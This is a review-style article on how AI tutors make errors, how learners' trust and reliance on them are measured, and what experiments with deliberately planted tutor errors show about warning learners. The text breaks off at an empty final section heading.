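# Telling Learners That an AI Tutor Can Be Wrong: Effects on Trust, Reliance and Learning

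## How AI tutors err and how trust in them is measured

An AI tutor is software that teaches by explaining, giving hints, answering questions or commenting on a student's work. Most new ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and writes its answers word by word. Khanmigo, from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, is a well-known example, and many students use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT for the same purpose. Some of what these tutors write is false, and it usually reads as smoothly as what is true. Designers and teachers therefore try to tell learners about the errors, hoping that learners will doubt the wrong answers and keep using the right ones. Judging whether this works requires knowing how the tutors go wrong and how researchers measure learners' responses.

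### Hints written in advance and hints composed on the spot

Older tutors are rule-based. For each problem, an author lays out the steps that lead to a solution and the mistakes students are likely to make, and writes hints to match. When a student enters a step, the program shows the matching hint. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) cites 200 to 300 hours of labour for one hour of material in highly structured tutors, or 50 to 100 hours with good authoring tools. Developers also have to foresee every mistake (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026, *Turning Errors into Successes*). This work makes the tutors accurate. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% accuracy for its rule-based algebra tutor, though that result was partly guaranteed because the same tutor supplied the answer key.

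An LLM tutor composes each reply from the problem, the conversation so far and the developer's instructions, rather than choosing from a list of prewritten hints. Usually nobody reads the reply before the student does. The tutor can respond to mistakes that no author foresaw, but it can also produce a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or has no support, and a different one for the next student. A wrong hint in a rule-based tutor stays in one place until someone fixes it, but an LLM may never repeat a wrong sentence, so its errors are much harder to find.

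Many products mix the two approaches. According to Khan Academy's *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*, Khanmigo is more accurate when it has human-written exercises, steps, hints and solutions. Khan Academy also uses a separate system to check the tutor's calculations.

### One algebra problem, three kinds of error

A problem from Asher and colleagues' experiment shows what can go wrong. A dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides x and y. One side of length x has a 10-foot gate, which needs no fencing. The student has to write the equation.

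One participant began with x + 2y = 500. The tutor, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, replied with a question about the perimeter without the gate, and the participant got 2x + 2y. The participant then removed a whole side to make room for the gate. The tutor's next question was whether the gate took up all of that side, which led the participant to the correct equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

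If the tutor had instead given the equation as 2x + 2y + 10 = 500, that would be a wrong result, the kind of error most people think of first.

If its explanation had instead been that the gate takes 5 feet off each of the two x sides, for a total of 10 feet, the equation would still be right but the reasoning would be false, because the gate is in only one side. Anyone who checked only the final answer would miss the error.

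The tutor could also have misjudged the participant's own work. If the participant had written 2x + 2y = 510, which is the correct equation with the 10 moved to the other side, a tutor comparing it with the model answer might have marked it wrong. Or it might have praised the incorrect equation x + 2y = 500.

Researchers who build tutors now screen for such misjudgements. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) uses a checklist to reject any conversation with a "false correction", in which the tutor marks a correct step wrong or confirms an incorrect one. The checklist has a separate entry for a student's mistake that the tutor never flags and never gets the student to fix. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses a rating form that rules out replies that invent errors in a correct solution. The unflagged mistake is probably the hardest for a learner to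 notice, because the tutor may not have said anything false.

### How often tutors err

In 2024 Pardos and Bhandari found that worked solutions from ChatGPT 3.5 failed a quality check on 32% of algebra and statistics problems. Taking the most common of ten answers cut the failure rate to nearly zero in algebra and 13% in statistics. In KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math*, the reporter Jill Barshay recalled typing the same correct algebra answer three times before Khanmigo accepted it.

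Models have become much better at getting the answer, but getting a whole conversation right is harder. Gupta and colleagues had evaluators play the student in 150 dialogues, covering 30 algebra problems with each of five ChatGPT models. The final answer was right in 88.6% of the dialogues, but reviewers judged only 56.6% free of any error. The second figure is rough because reviewers could differ widely. For the model o1-preview, one judged 22 of the 30 dialogues error-free and the other judged 15. The faults they noted included six right answers that rested on faulty steps and four refusals to accept the student's correct answer.

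*Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of how well LLMs judge a student's work. It used 516 half-finished logic proofs from a university tutoring system. Seven LLMs each proposed a next step for every proof, playing the student, and then commented on that step, playing the tutor. Each LLM played the tutor in three versions, which differed in how much it could see of the expert solution and of earlier feedback. This produced 10,836 pairs of step and feedback. Propositional logic has a fixed set of rules, so a computer can list every valid step. The researchers therefore knew whether each step was optimal, valid but roundabout, or wrong.

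The models were close to perfect on optimal steps but poor on the rest, where they made different errors. Llama 3.3 rejected 91% of the valid but roundabout steps, though this figure comes from a small number of cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected only 13% of the roundabout steps but accepted 71% of the wrong ones. GPT-4.1 rejected 39% of the roundabout steps and accepted 29% of the wrong ones. Giving the models the full expert solution made almost no difference.

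Those percentages probably don't carry over to a classroom. The models are old by now, no real student wrote the steps, and each model was marking its own work, so whatever confusion produced a wrong step could easily survive the marking. But the pattern turns up elsewhere in milder form. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, had the newer Claude Opus 4.6 mark handwritten exams in a computer graphics course. Its comments were accurate on 97.8% of the items that earned full marks and on 92.8% of the items that lost marks. (One course, with its own teacher as the only judge.)

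The worst recent error figures come from *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026), in which 23 German fifth- and sixth-graders programmed in Scratch, a language of snap-together blocks, with a voice tutor that could see their screens. The tutor ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, and 17.0% of its 1,170 replies about the task contained a central factual error. In the 603 replies where the child had made a mistake that needed addressing, the tutor missed it 61.5% of the time. It invented mistakes in 4.1% of all replies. The voice sounded natural in 97.9% of replies, so it gave the children little help in spotting errors.

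The tutor missed only 15.7% of errors when an adult tried the same tasks beforehand in a quiet room and opened each conversation by describing the error. Models do better still on written dialogues. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) reports that a text version of Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the student's mistake 100% of the time, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.5 Instant and DeepSeek V4 Flash all scored above 91%. Locating the mistake was harder (72.5 to 78%). An automatic judge did the scoring, so the 100% may be too high. Most of the gap is probably still real, because a tidy transcript is much easier to interpret than a screen full of blocks and messages from an eleven-year-old who most often writes "yes".

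Giving the tutor the answer also helps reduce errors, though it is hard to say by how much. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi counted five factual errors in 3,617 messages, or 0.1%.

The model had the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. However, the count covers only messages that supervising tutors edited, so it misses any errors they approved without editing. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, also gave the model the correct answers, in their case to a statistics mock exam, and found errors in about 7% of 2,389 comments. They used GPT-4 in January 2024 and counted anything that might mislead a first-semester student, which explains some of the difference.

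Recent counts of factual errors range from one in a thousand messages to about one in six, depending on the subject, the setting and what counts as an error. Newer models will presumably get fewer facts wrong, but it is less clear whether they will understand a confused child any better. Human tutors also make mistakes. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), students reported five mistakes by human tutors and five by AI tutors, such as misreading questions and marking right answers wrong.

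### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust is a learner's belief about how likely the tutor is to be right, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the tutor wrote. A student can doubt a hint and follow it anyway because the homework is due. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the tutor is right, both overall and on the kind of question at hand. The kind of question matters because a learner who correctly believes that the tutor is right 80% of the time may still not know which answers are wrong.

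*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) adds two steps before reliance, skepticism and verification. Skepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification means checking the answer against another source. With an AI tutor, working the problem out also counts as verification. A person may try to verify an answer and still miss the error.

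Researchers need to measure skepticism, verification and reliance separately because a change in one is weak evidence of a change in the others. If students keep accepting wrong answers after their school posts a warning, they may not have read it, may have become doubtful but not checked, or may have checked and missed the mistake. Rewriting the warning would help only in the first case. Yet of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all examine reliance, six examine verification and only two examine skepticism.

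Questionnaires can measure learners' trust in a tutor, but not whether they act on it. In Jacobs and colleagues' study, 39.1% of the children still trusted the voice tutor's answers to be always correct after a video had explained that it could be wrong. This figure doesn't show how many of them followed a wrong instruction. Satisfaction is an even weaker proxy. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people enjoyed searching more with an LLM, even when their decisions were less accurate.

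### Putting numbers on reliance

Overreliance is measured as the share of the tutor's wrong answers that the learner accepts, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that the learner rejects or ignores. One well-known cause of underreliance is algorithm aversion, where people avoid an automated adviser after seeing it err, even though it performs better than the alternative.

For numerical answers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which records how far a person moves towards the adviser:

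weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a student estimates 18% of 250 as 40, the tutor gives 45, and the student settles on 44. The weight given to the tutor's answer is (44 − 40) ÷ (45 − 40) = 0.8. A weight of 0 means the student ignored the tutor, and 1 means the student adopted its answer fully. If the student can only accept or reject the answer, each answer scores 1 or 0, and the average is the share accepted.

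Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks like spotting a faint signal in noise, separates two things that these rates mix together. Imagine that every tutor answer strikes the learner as more or less plausible. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap, and the learner accepts whatever clears some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, so it captures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Bias, written c, describes where the threshold sits. If H is the share of right answers accepted and F the share of wrong answers accepted, then

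d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve (z of 0.5 is 0, and z of 0.9 is about 1.28). A negative c means a lean towards accepting.

The invented figures below describe a learner who sees 100 tutor answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and whose own initial answer differs from the tutor's each time. The first column of numbers shows this learner with no notice about errors, and the other two show what might happen after a notice.

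| | No notice | Doubts everything more | Spots errors better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers: accepted / rejected | 72 / 8 | 56 / 24 | 72 / 8 |
| Wrong answers: accepted / rejected | 12 / 8 | 6 / 14 | 4 / 16 |
| Overreliance | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Underreliance | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Average weight of advice | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| Bias (c) | −0.77 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
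| Correct decisions out of 100 | 80 | 70 | 88 |

With no notice, H is 0.9 and F is 0.6, so d′ = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. In the middle column, overreliance halves, so the notice would look successful in a study that reported only overreliance. But the learner now rejects 24 right answers instead of 8 and makes ten fewer correct decisions overall. Sensitivity barely changes; the learner has just raised the threshold for accepting an answer. In the last column, the learner is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and d′ doubles. The average weight of advice falls in both cases, so researchers have to calculate it separately for right and wrong advice to tell the two cases apart.

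Using signal detection poses practical problems. A learner who already had the same answer as the tutor hasn't relied on it, so careful experiments collect a first answer before showing the tutor's. Researchers also need enough wrong answers from the tutor, and often plant them, so the error rate in an experiment may be far higher than a real tutor's. Perhaps for these reasons, signal detection is still rare in this research. Blanchard and colleagues' table lists it as an outcome for only one of 18 studies.

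### Ways to tell learners

A designer has five main options. The sample wordings are illustrations.

- A general warning is a fixed notice, the same for every answer: "This tutor can make mistakes. Check its answers." It costs almost nothing to add.
- A stated error rate puts a number on the problem: "In tests on algebra homework, about 7 in 100 of this tutor's comments contained an error." Someone has to choose the number, and a rate from tidy test dialogues could badly mislead a class of eleven-year-olds.
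- Answer-level uncertainty attaches a signal to one particular answer: "Low confidence. About 6 in 10 answers with this label are right." The signal often comes from the model's own estimate of its confidence, which can itself be off.
- Sources to check give the learner somewhere to look: "This uses the perimeter rule on page 88 of your textbook. Open the page and compare."
- Examples of typical failures describe where the tutor tends to go wrong: "This tutor sometimes marks a correct equation wrong because you wrote it in a different form. If it rejects 2x + 2y = 510, try moving the 10 across before you change your answer." To write one of these, the designer first has to find out what the tutor's typical failures are.

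## Theory: when telling learners about errors should help

The usual theory of reliance on machines comes from studies of cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is relying on it too little. Misuse can lead people to monitor a machine badly or make biased decisions. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Telling learners that an AI tutor can be wrong may correct misuse, but it can easily cause disuse.

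Lee and See trace both failures partly to badly calibrated trust. They add a second measure, resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in what the machine can do. Suppose a tutor is right 95% of the time in arithmetic and 65% of the time in geometry, and a student asks equally often about each. If the student expects it to be right 80% of the time in both, the student's trust is well calibrated on average but has no resolution. The student will trust the tutor too much in geometry and too little in arithmetic.

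When conditions are good, people can achieve resolution, meaning that their trust reflects differences in reliability. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Those operators could tell the controllers apart, but an LLM tutor answers arithmetic and geometry questions in the same window and tone, which may make it harder for learners to trust it more on one topic than the other.

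### What doubt costs without a check

Suppose a tutor answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A learner working alone would get half of the 100 right, including half of the 10 the tutor gets wrong.

| What the learner does | Final answers right |
|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 | 90 |
| Rejects 20 at random and answers those alone | 82 |
| Rejects 20 that include all 10 errors and answers those alone | 90 |
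| Checks 20 at random, and every check succeeds | 92 |
| Checks 20 that include all 10 errors, and every check succeeds | 100 |

If the learner rejects 20 of the tutor's 100 answers at random, 72 of the 80 accepted answers are right. The learner gets 10 of the other 20 right, for a total of 82, compared with 90 from accepting every answer. The total falls because each rejected answer had a 90% chance of being right, and the learner's replacement has only a 50% chance. Even if the 20 rejected answers include all ten of the tutor's errors, the learner only breaks even at 90, because the learner also rejects ten right answers. Doubting answers without checking them or being able to tell which are wrong can therefore lower accuracy. Rejecting the tutor's answer raises accuracy only on questions where the learner is more likely to be right than the tutor.

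Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to separate the amount of doubt from where the doubt falls. They define a person's reliance level as a probability:

reliance level = P(the final answer is the AI's, given that the AI's answer and the person's own differ)

They then compare the person with an ideal chooser, who picks between the two answers using all the available information. Call the ideal chooser's score R and the person's actual score B. A third score, Rm, belongs to an ideal chooser who has to accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the person does. The losses are

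reliance loss = R − Rm and discrimination loss = Rm − B

(Guo and colleagues also divide both by the most that an ideal chooser could gain over the better of the AI alone and the human alone.)

The learner who rejected 20 answers at random scored 82. If the learner and tutor never make the same mistake, they disagree on 55 of the 100 questions. The tutor is right on 45 of these, the learner on 5, and neither on the other 5. An ideal chooser who could always tell which answer was right would side with the learner on 5 questions and score 95. The random rejecter overrides the tutor in about 11 of the 55 disagreements. An ideal chooser who also had to override 11 would reject the tutor's ten wrong answers and one right answer, and score 94. Of the 13 points between the learner's score and the ideal, one is therefore due to how many answers the learner overrode and 12 to which ones.

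Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants relied on the AI more than an ideal chooser would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their shortfall from the ideal came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. The main calculation inflates the ideal score by giving the ideal chooser too much hindsight, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

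Another of their reanalyses fits the theory less well. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap explaining its prediction, while reliance loss was about the same in both groups. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every answer, so it shouldn't help anyone pick out the errors. Perhaps people who knew how good the AI was overrode it only when they had a strong reason to. The AI was also so much better than the participants that overriding it could hardly ever help.

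The ideal chooser in the example gets only 95 questions right because both answers are wrong on the other five. Getting those five right requires new information, which means checking.

### When a check is worth making

Nobody can check everything. Lee and See discuss the idea that operators who miss some failures may still be monitoring optimally, because they are balancing the cost of monitoring against the chance of a failure. The same reasoning gives a rule for learners. Let

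- p be the chance that the tutor's answer is wrong,
- q the chance that a check finds the error if there is one,
- L the cost of absorbing the error, and
- c the cost of the check.

A learner who doesn't check can expect to lose p × L. A learner who checks pays c for certain, and still absorbs the error when the check misses it, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − q) × L. Checking is cheaper when

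p × q × L > c

If a wrong method takes 20 minutes to unlearn and a one-minute check finds half of the errors, the threshold is p = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 20) = 0.1. Checking then saves time on average when the tutor is wrong more than one time in ten.

The error rates found so far fall on both sides of that line. Checking every time would be worthwhile with the Scratch voice tutor, which made a central error in 17% of its replies about the task, but not with the statistics tutor, which made errors in 7% of its comments. A student who read a warning about the statistics tutor, believed it and did nothing might therefore be reasoning well.

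These values are invented, and L is especially hard to estimate. A wrong method learned the night before an exam can do much more harm than a wrong date in a history essay. A student who wants to finish the homework may count only the lost mark, while a teacher would count the misconception. Both could follow the rule and still disagree about whether to check.

Checking an answer also takes attention. Lee and See report that people whose only task was to monitor an automated system caught almost all of its failures, but people who had other tasks at the same time missed many more, even when they were experienced pilots. A student who checks a tutor's answers while working on a hard problem is also doing more than one task.

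### What each kind of notice changes

A general warning raises the learner's estimate of p for every answer. If a student thought the tutor was wrong 2% of the time and now thinks 6%, the student's behavior should not change, because both figures are below the 10% threshold. If the warning pushes the estimate above the threshold, the student should check everything, which few students will do. In practice, learners find some answers more plausible than others, and a warning will push their estimates over the threshold for the answers they already partly doubted. How much this helps depends on how well they can guess which answers are wrong.

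Some evidence suggests that telling people about errors can help. Lee and See cite a study of pilots using a display that predicted the paths of aircraft. Knowing that the predictions were not completely reliable helped the pilots calibrate their trust and divide their attention sensibly between the predictions and the raw data. But the pilots were experts and could look at the raw data, so q was probably high and c low. A fourteen-year-old reading an explanation of logarithms has neither the expertise nor the raw data to check it against.

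Telling students how uncertain each answer is lets p differ between answers. In the earlier example of 100 answers with 10 errors, a student who checks nothing loses 10 × 20 = 200 minutes. Checking everything takes 100 minutes and misses five errors, which take another 100 minutes, so the total is also 200. If the tutor labels 20 answers "low confidence" and 8 of the 10 errors are among them, p is 0.4 in that group, well above the threshold, and 0.025 in the rest, well below it. A student who checks only the labelled answers spends 20 minutes, finds four errors and loses 120 minutes to the other six, for a total of 140. If the labels fell at random, the labelled group would hold only two errors and the total would again be 200, so the whole 60-minute saving comes from how well the labels separate right answers from wrong ones.

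Giving learners sources to check affects both c and q. If a page reference cuts a check from a minute to 15 seconds, the threshold drops from 10% to 2.5%. An explanation from the tutor doesn't necessarily lower the threshold. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that it may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

Examples of typical failures change p for one kind of answer and probably raise q too, because the student knows what to look for. They may also do less damage to trust in the tutor's correct answers. In studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results hurt trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

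### Why novices gain least from checking

The learners who most need to catch errors are usually the worst at finding them. With L at 20 minutes and c at one minute, the threshold rises quickly as q falls:

| Chance that a check finds the error (q) | Error rate above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.05 | never |

A novice who checks a right answer can also replace it with a wrong one. If the learner in the earlier example checks 20 answers at random, about 18 are right and 2 are wrong. With q at 0.5, the learner corrects one of the wrong answers. If the learner also replaces more than one of the 18 right answers with wrong ones, not checking would have been better.

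Novices seem to be aware of their limited knowledge. Lee and See report that people with low confidence in their own ability rely more on automation. In a study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance less in an unfamiliar city than in a familiar one.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) analyses the underlying difficulty, asking how a novice who has no opinions of their own to judge by can decide which of two rival experts to believe. Many of the statements in an expert's argument are "esoteric", meaning that the novice can't establish whether they are true, unlike "exoteric" statements, which the novice can check. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

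Most of this is evidence about the speaker, so it could help a student decide how much to trust a tutor overall, but it wouldn't show which answers are wrong. An expert's manner is not much help either. Goldman allows that quick, smooth replies may hint at mastery, but points out that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can reply this way without knowing the subject. LLM tutors can also sound fluent when they lack the knowledge.

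Agreement needs care as well. A student who doubts the tutor may well ask another chatbot. Goldman shows, using Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence, that a second opinion adds something only if

P(second agrees, given that the first is right) > P(second agrees, given that the first is wrong)

When a learner checks the tutor's answer with a second chatbot, q in the checking rule is the chance that the second chatbot contradicts the tutor when the tutor is wrong. That chance could be quite low if both products run on the same model. If the second chatbot always repeated the tutor's answer, it would agree whether the tutor was right or wrong, so its agreement would be no evidence that the answer was correct.

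Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but a novice who can't judge today's answer presumably couldn't judge last week's either. He answers that a statement only experts can judge (an "esoteric" one) can later become one that novices can judge too (an "exoteric" one). For example, only an expert can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether the prediction was right.

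Schoolwork offers many chances of this kind. One example is the wrong equation for the dog daycare's fence, 2x + 2y + 10 = 500. A student who can't see what is wrong with it can still try a yard that fits it, with x = 100 and y = 145. The perimeter is 490 feet and the gate takes up 10, so the yard needs 480 feet of fencing, but the daycare has 500. This arithmetic shows the student that the equation is wrong. Students can also find errors by running a program or substituting a solution back into an equation. They can't test an explanation of why the First World War began in this way, so q depends on the subject as well as on the student.

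### Credibility and repetition

Psychologists study advice with a set-up called the judge-adviser system. One person, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies. In numerical tasks, judges move about a third of the way towards the adviser's estimate on average (a weight of advice of roughly 0.33). They move further when the adviser seems expert or confident, and when the task is difficult.

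A warning should therefore make a tutor seem less credible, so that learners give its answers less weight. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested this prediction on medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. Because credibility is a judgement about the tutor as a whole, learners should give less weight to right answers as well as wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the warning raises the threshold for accepting an answer but does not change sensitivity, which is how well learners can tell right answers from wrong ones.

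Other findings in the review suggest that a warning could have a weaker effect, or even the opposite one. Some advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gained influence, because people took the disclosure as a sign of expertise. Students might likewise take a notice about errors as a sign that the tutor's makers are careful. People who had not made their own estimate also ended up closer to the adviser's. Many students ask the tutor before trying the problem, so they have no answer of their own to use instead, even if a warning makes them doubt the tutor's.

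A warning given beforehand might help most after the learner first sees the tutor make a mistake. Kämmer and colleagues report that people don't dislike advisers for expressing uncertainty, but do find advisers less credible if they were very confident and turned out to be wrong. Lee and See note that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they find that it isn't. On this account, the main benefit of a warning is to prevent underreliance, whereas most designers want it to prevent overreliance.

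By then, though, students may have stopped noticing the warning. Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Applying this to a fixed notice is an extrapolation, since the notice isn't an alarm, but a student who treats it as one will find that it was false for 90 answers out of 100.

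Checking may even teach students to ignore the notice. If the tutor is wrong 10% of the time and a check catches half of the errors, each check has a 5% chance of finding one. A student who checks ten answers then has a 60% chance of finding no errors. For a novice who catches only one error in ten, the chance is 90%. These students could reasonably conclude that the tutor is better than the notice implies, and novices will find checking most reassuring because they miss the most errors.

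### Is calibrated reliance the right goal for learners?

So far the goal has been a right final answer, which makes sense for a pilot but less so for a student, who is meant to learn. The learner who accepts all 100 answers hands in a worksheet with 90 right, but may get only half the questions right in an exam without the tutor. Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern in a school experiment, where students with an ordinary chatbot did better in practice but worse in the exam. Even a student who knew exactly when to trust the tutor could accept every right answer and learn nothing. The learner who rejected 20 answers at random and scored 82 might learn more, having at least worked through 20 problems.

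The checking rule can take this into account. Let b be what the learner gains from doing the check whether or not there is an error to find, measured in minutes of later study saved. Checking now pays when

p × q × L + b > c

If working a problem out takes five minutes and saves six minutes of revision, it is worth doing even with a tutor that is never wrong. Looking the answer up might catch just as many errors while teaching much less. So the objection that calibration isn't enough is correct, and designers have a reason to prefer checks that make the student do the work.

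Learners still need calibrated trust to learn from a fallible tutor's feedback, although such trust won't produce learning by itself. Suppose a learner tries all 100 problems before looking at the tutor's answers, and they disagree on 55. The tutor is right on 45 of those, and the learner should find out why. The learner is right on five and would unlearn something true by accepting the tutor's answer. Both are wrong on the other five. The learner can't tell these cases apart through hard work alone.

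Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, go further and argue that schools should make calibrated trust an explicit goal. They write that calibrated trust requires a reasonably accurate idea of what a system can do and where it fails, and that people have to learn this. Their argument is about lessons on machine learning, and they report no experiment. It is still an open question whether such lessons would help a student judge an algebra hint.

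Learning the subject should also raise q. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which the monitoring of an engine display was normally automated. People who did the monitoring by hand for ten minutes were substantially better afterwards at detecting failures of the automation. Students presumably get better at spotting a tutor's errors in much the same way when they work through problems themselves, and they miss that practice if they only accept the tutor's answers.

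## Experiments in which the tutor gives wrong answers

Researchers plant errors in a tutor's responses to find out how many of them learners catch and how much harm the missed ones do. The results seem inconsistent. In one experiment, wrong answers cut learners' accuracy by more than half, but in another, learners still made progress even though their feedback contained an error every time.

### Learners with a textbook and a reason to check

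*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics, programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic at hand, and placed it in a site much like the online course platform Coursera. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. They could check its replies in an online textbook or with a search engine. Each reply also had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid participants a small bonus for using it.

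Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from the university where Li works. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, while a group whose chatbot made no errors got 60 to 66%. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but such differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more.

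Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the accuracy figures limit how many could have. Suppose everyone who noticed an error then did as well as the error-free group, at about 63%. Even if everyone else got every problem wrong, no more than 44% of learners could have noticed, because that share alone would produce the observed accuracy of 28%. So most learners either missed the errors or noticed something was wrong but couldn't work out the right answer.

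The chatbot errors that learners missed also lowered their self-efficacy, or belief in their own ability. Perhaps some learners reasoned correctly, saw that the chatbot gave a different answer, and concluded they were bad at statistics.

Li and colleagues' interviews and surveys suggest some reasons why participants didn't check more of the chatbot's replies. Some opened the textbook only when a reply clashed with what they already knew, which rarely happens to someone who knows little or has the same misconception. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better, especially on topics that were new to them. Checking would have taken little effort and might well have caught errors, but these learners saw no reason to do it. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

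People who had used chatbots less and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report errors. Women and learners with less prior knowledge had larger drops in accuracy when they met errors. The release doesn't explain the gap between men and women, and that finding is tentative until another study replicates it.

The report button under every reply, and the bonus tied to it, already suggested to learners that some replies were wrong. That is arguably a stronger hint than a warning in small print, yet learners still missed most of the errors. Because every participant had the button, the experiment can't show how much it helped. Learners might have caught even fewer errors without it.

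### Students who are asked to look for errors

Learners are much better at spotting wrong answers when judging the answer is their whole task. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four physics problems with solutions by GPT-5.1. Two of the solutions were wrong. The students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions but also rejected 21.1% of the right ones.

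These students could tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well (in signal detection terms, d′ is about 2.2), though they leaned towards rejecting solutions (c is about +0.3). That lean is reasonable when half of the solutions are wrong. But if a tutor were right 95 times in 100, students who judged its answers the same way would reject 20 right answers and catch four or five wrong ones. They would presumably become less wary as they found out how good the tutor was, and would then miss more of its errors.

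These students had all taken or were taking a course in the subject, and their only task was to judge the solutions. Li and colleagues' participants varied in prior knowledge and had to judge the chatbot's replies while working through problems. The two studies also disagree about experience with AI. Deutsch and Oca found that students who used AI more often were worse at judging its solutions, whereas in the statistics experiment people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. Frequent use could teach people how chatbots fail, or it could make them accept answers out of habit. The engineering study had only 38 volunteers from one university and used four problems, so its result is too weak to settle the question.

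Students can miss errors even when they know that a solution contains them. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 power engineering students had to identify three mistakes in a solution by ChatGPT o1. Eleven found all three and seven found none. One student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's answer, arrived at the same wrong answer, and then didn't know how to proceed.

### Feedback that is wrong every time

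In 2025, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups on an online maths platform. Three groups received LLM-generated feedback on twelve problems, with errors in none, half or all of it. The fourth received no feedback. Learning gain was the change in learners' scores on two questions per lesson, which they answered before and after.

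The group with accurate feedback and the group whose feedback always contained an error both gained significantly more than the group with no feedback. The learners who received the errors also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion than those without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors, so they spent longer on the feedback and thought harder about the mathematics.

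That may be right, and it fits the finding that learners rated feedback with more errors as less accurate. But the researchers didn't control how long anyone spent, so the experiment can't separate useful thinking from being stuck. A simpler explanation is that feedback with an error is usually still partly correct. A solution with the right method and a mistake in the last line still teaches the method, and the experiment compared this feedback with no feedback at all.

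The tests before and after also used the same questions, so learners could improve by remembering them. All four groups had this advantage, so it can't explain why one group gained more than another. But the results don't show whether learners could have solved a new problem of the same kind, or would have remembered anything a month later.

The group with errors in half of its feedback is the most like a real class, though current tutors make errors far less often. Of the groups that received feedback, it was also the only one without a significant gain. This is weak evidence that occasional errors are worse than constant ones, though learners who have just seen several good explanations may become less careful. With about 63 people per group, a gain can be significant in one group and not in another without any real difference between them.

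(The published abstract contradicts itself on whether learners found the all-wrong feedback more useful or less, so the study is no guide on that point.)

### Examples that learners know are wrong

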